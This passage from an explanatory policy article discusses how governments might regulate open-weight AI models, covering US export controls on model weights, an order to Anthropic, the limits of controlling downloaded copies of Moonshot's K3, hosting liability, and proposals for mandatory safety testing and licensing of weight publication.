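American export controls have had a similar limitation. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but it didn't cover open weights, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. According to Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, the government planned to rescind the rule formally by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

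The June 2026 order to Anthropic had an immediate effect because Anthropic ran the models itself. The order "effectively withdrew a technology globally", according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, which also asks whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. A comparable order to Moonshot could not disable copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

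In September 2026, Lawfare described a debate in the United States that included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such liability would affect the cloud companies from which Moonshot hopes to collect fees, but not someone who ran K3 privately. It might also leave Moonshot with fewer licensed hosts, and so with less information about how people use the model.

Other writers want rules for developers instead. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their origin. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Schiffer warns in Just Security that shutting down American open-weight development would push other countries towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

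A government could go further and require developers to get a licence to publish weights, as distinct from the licences that owners grant to use a model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any such system should include free speech protections regardless.
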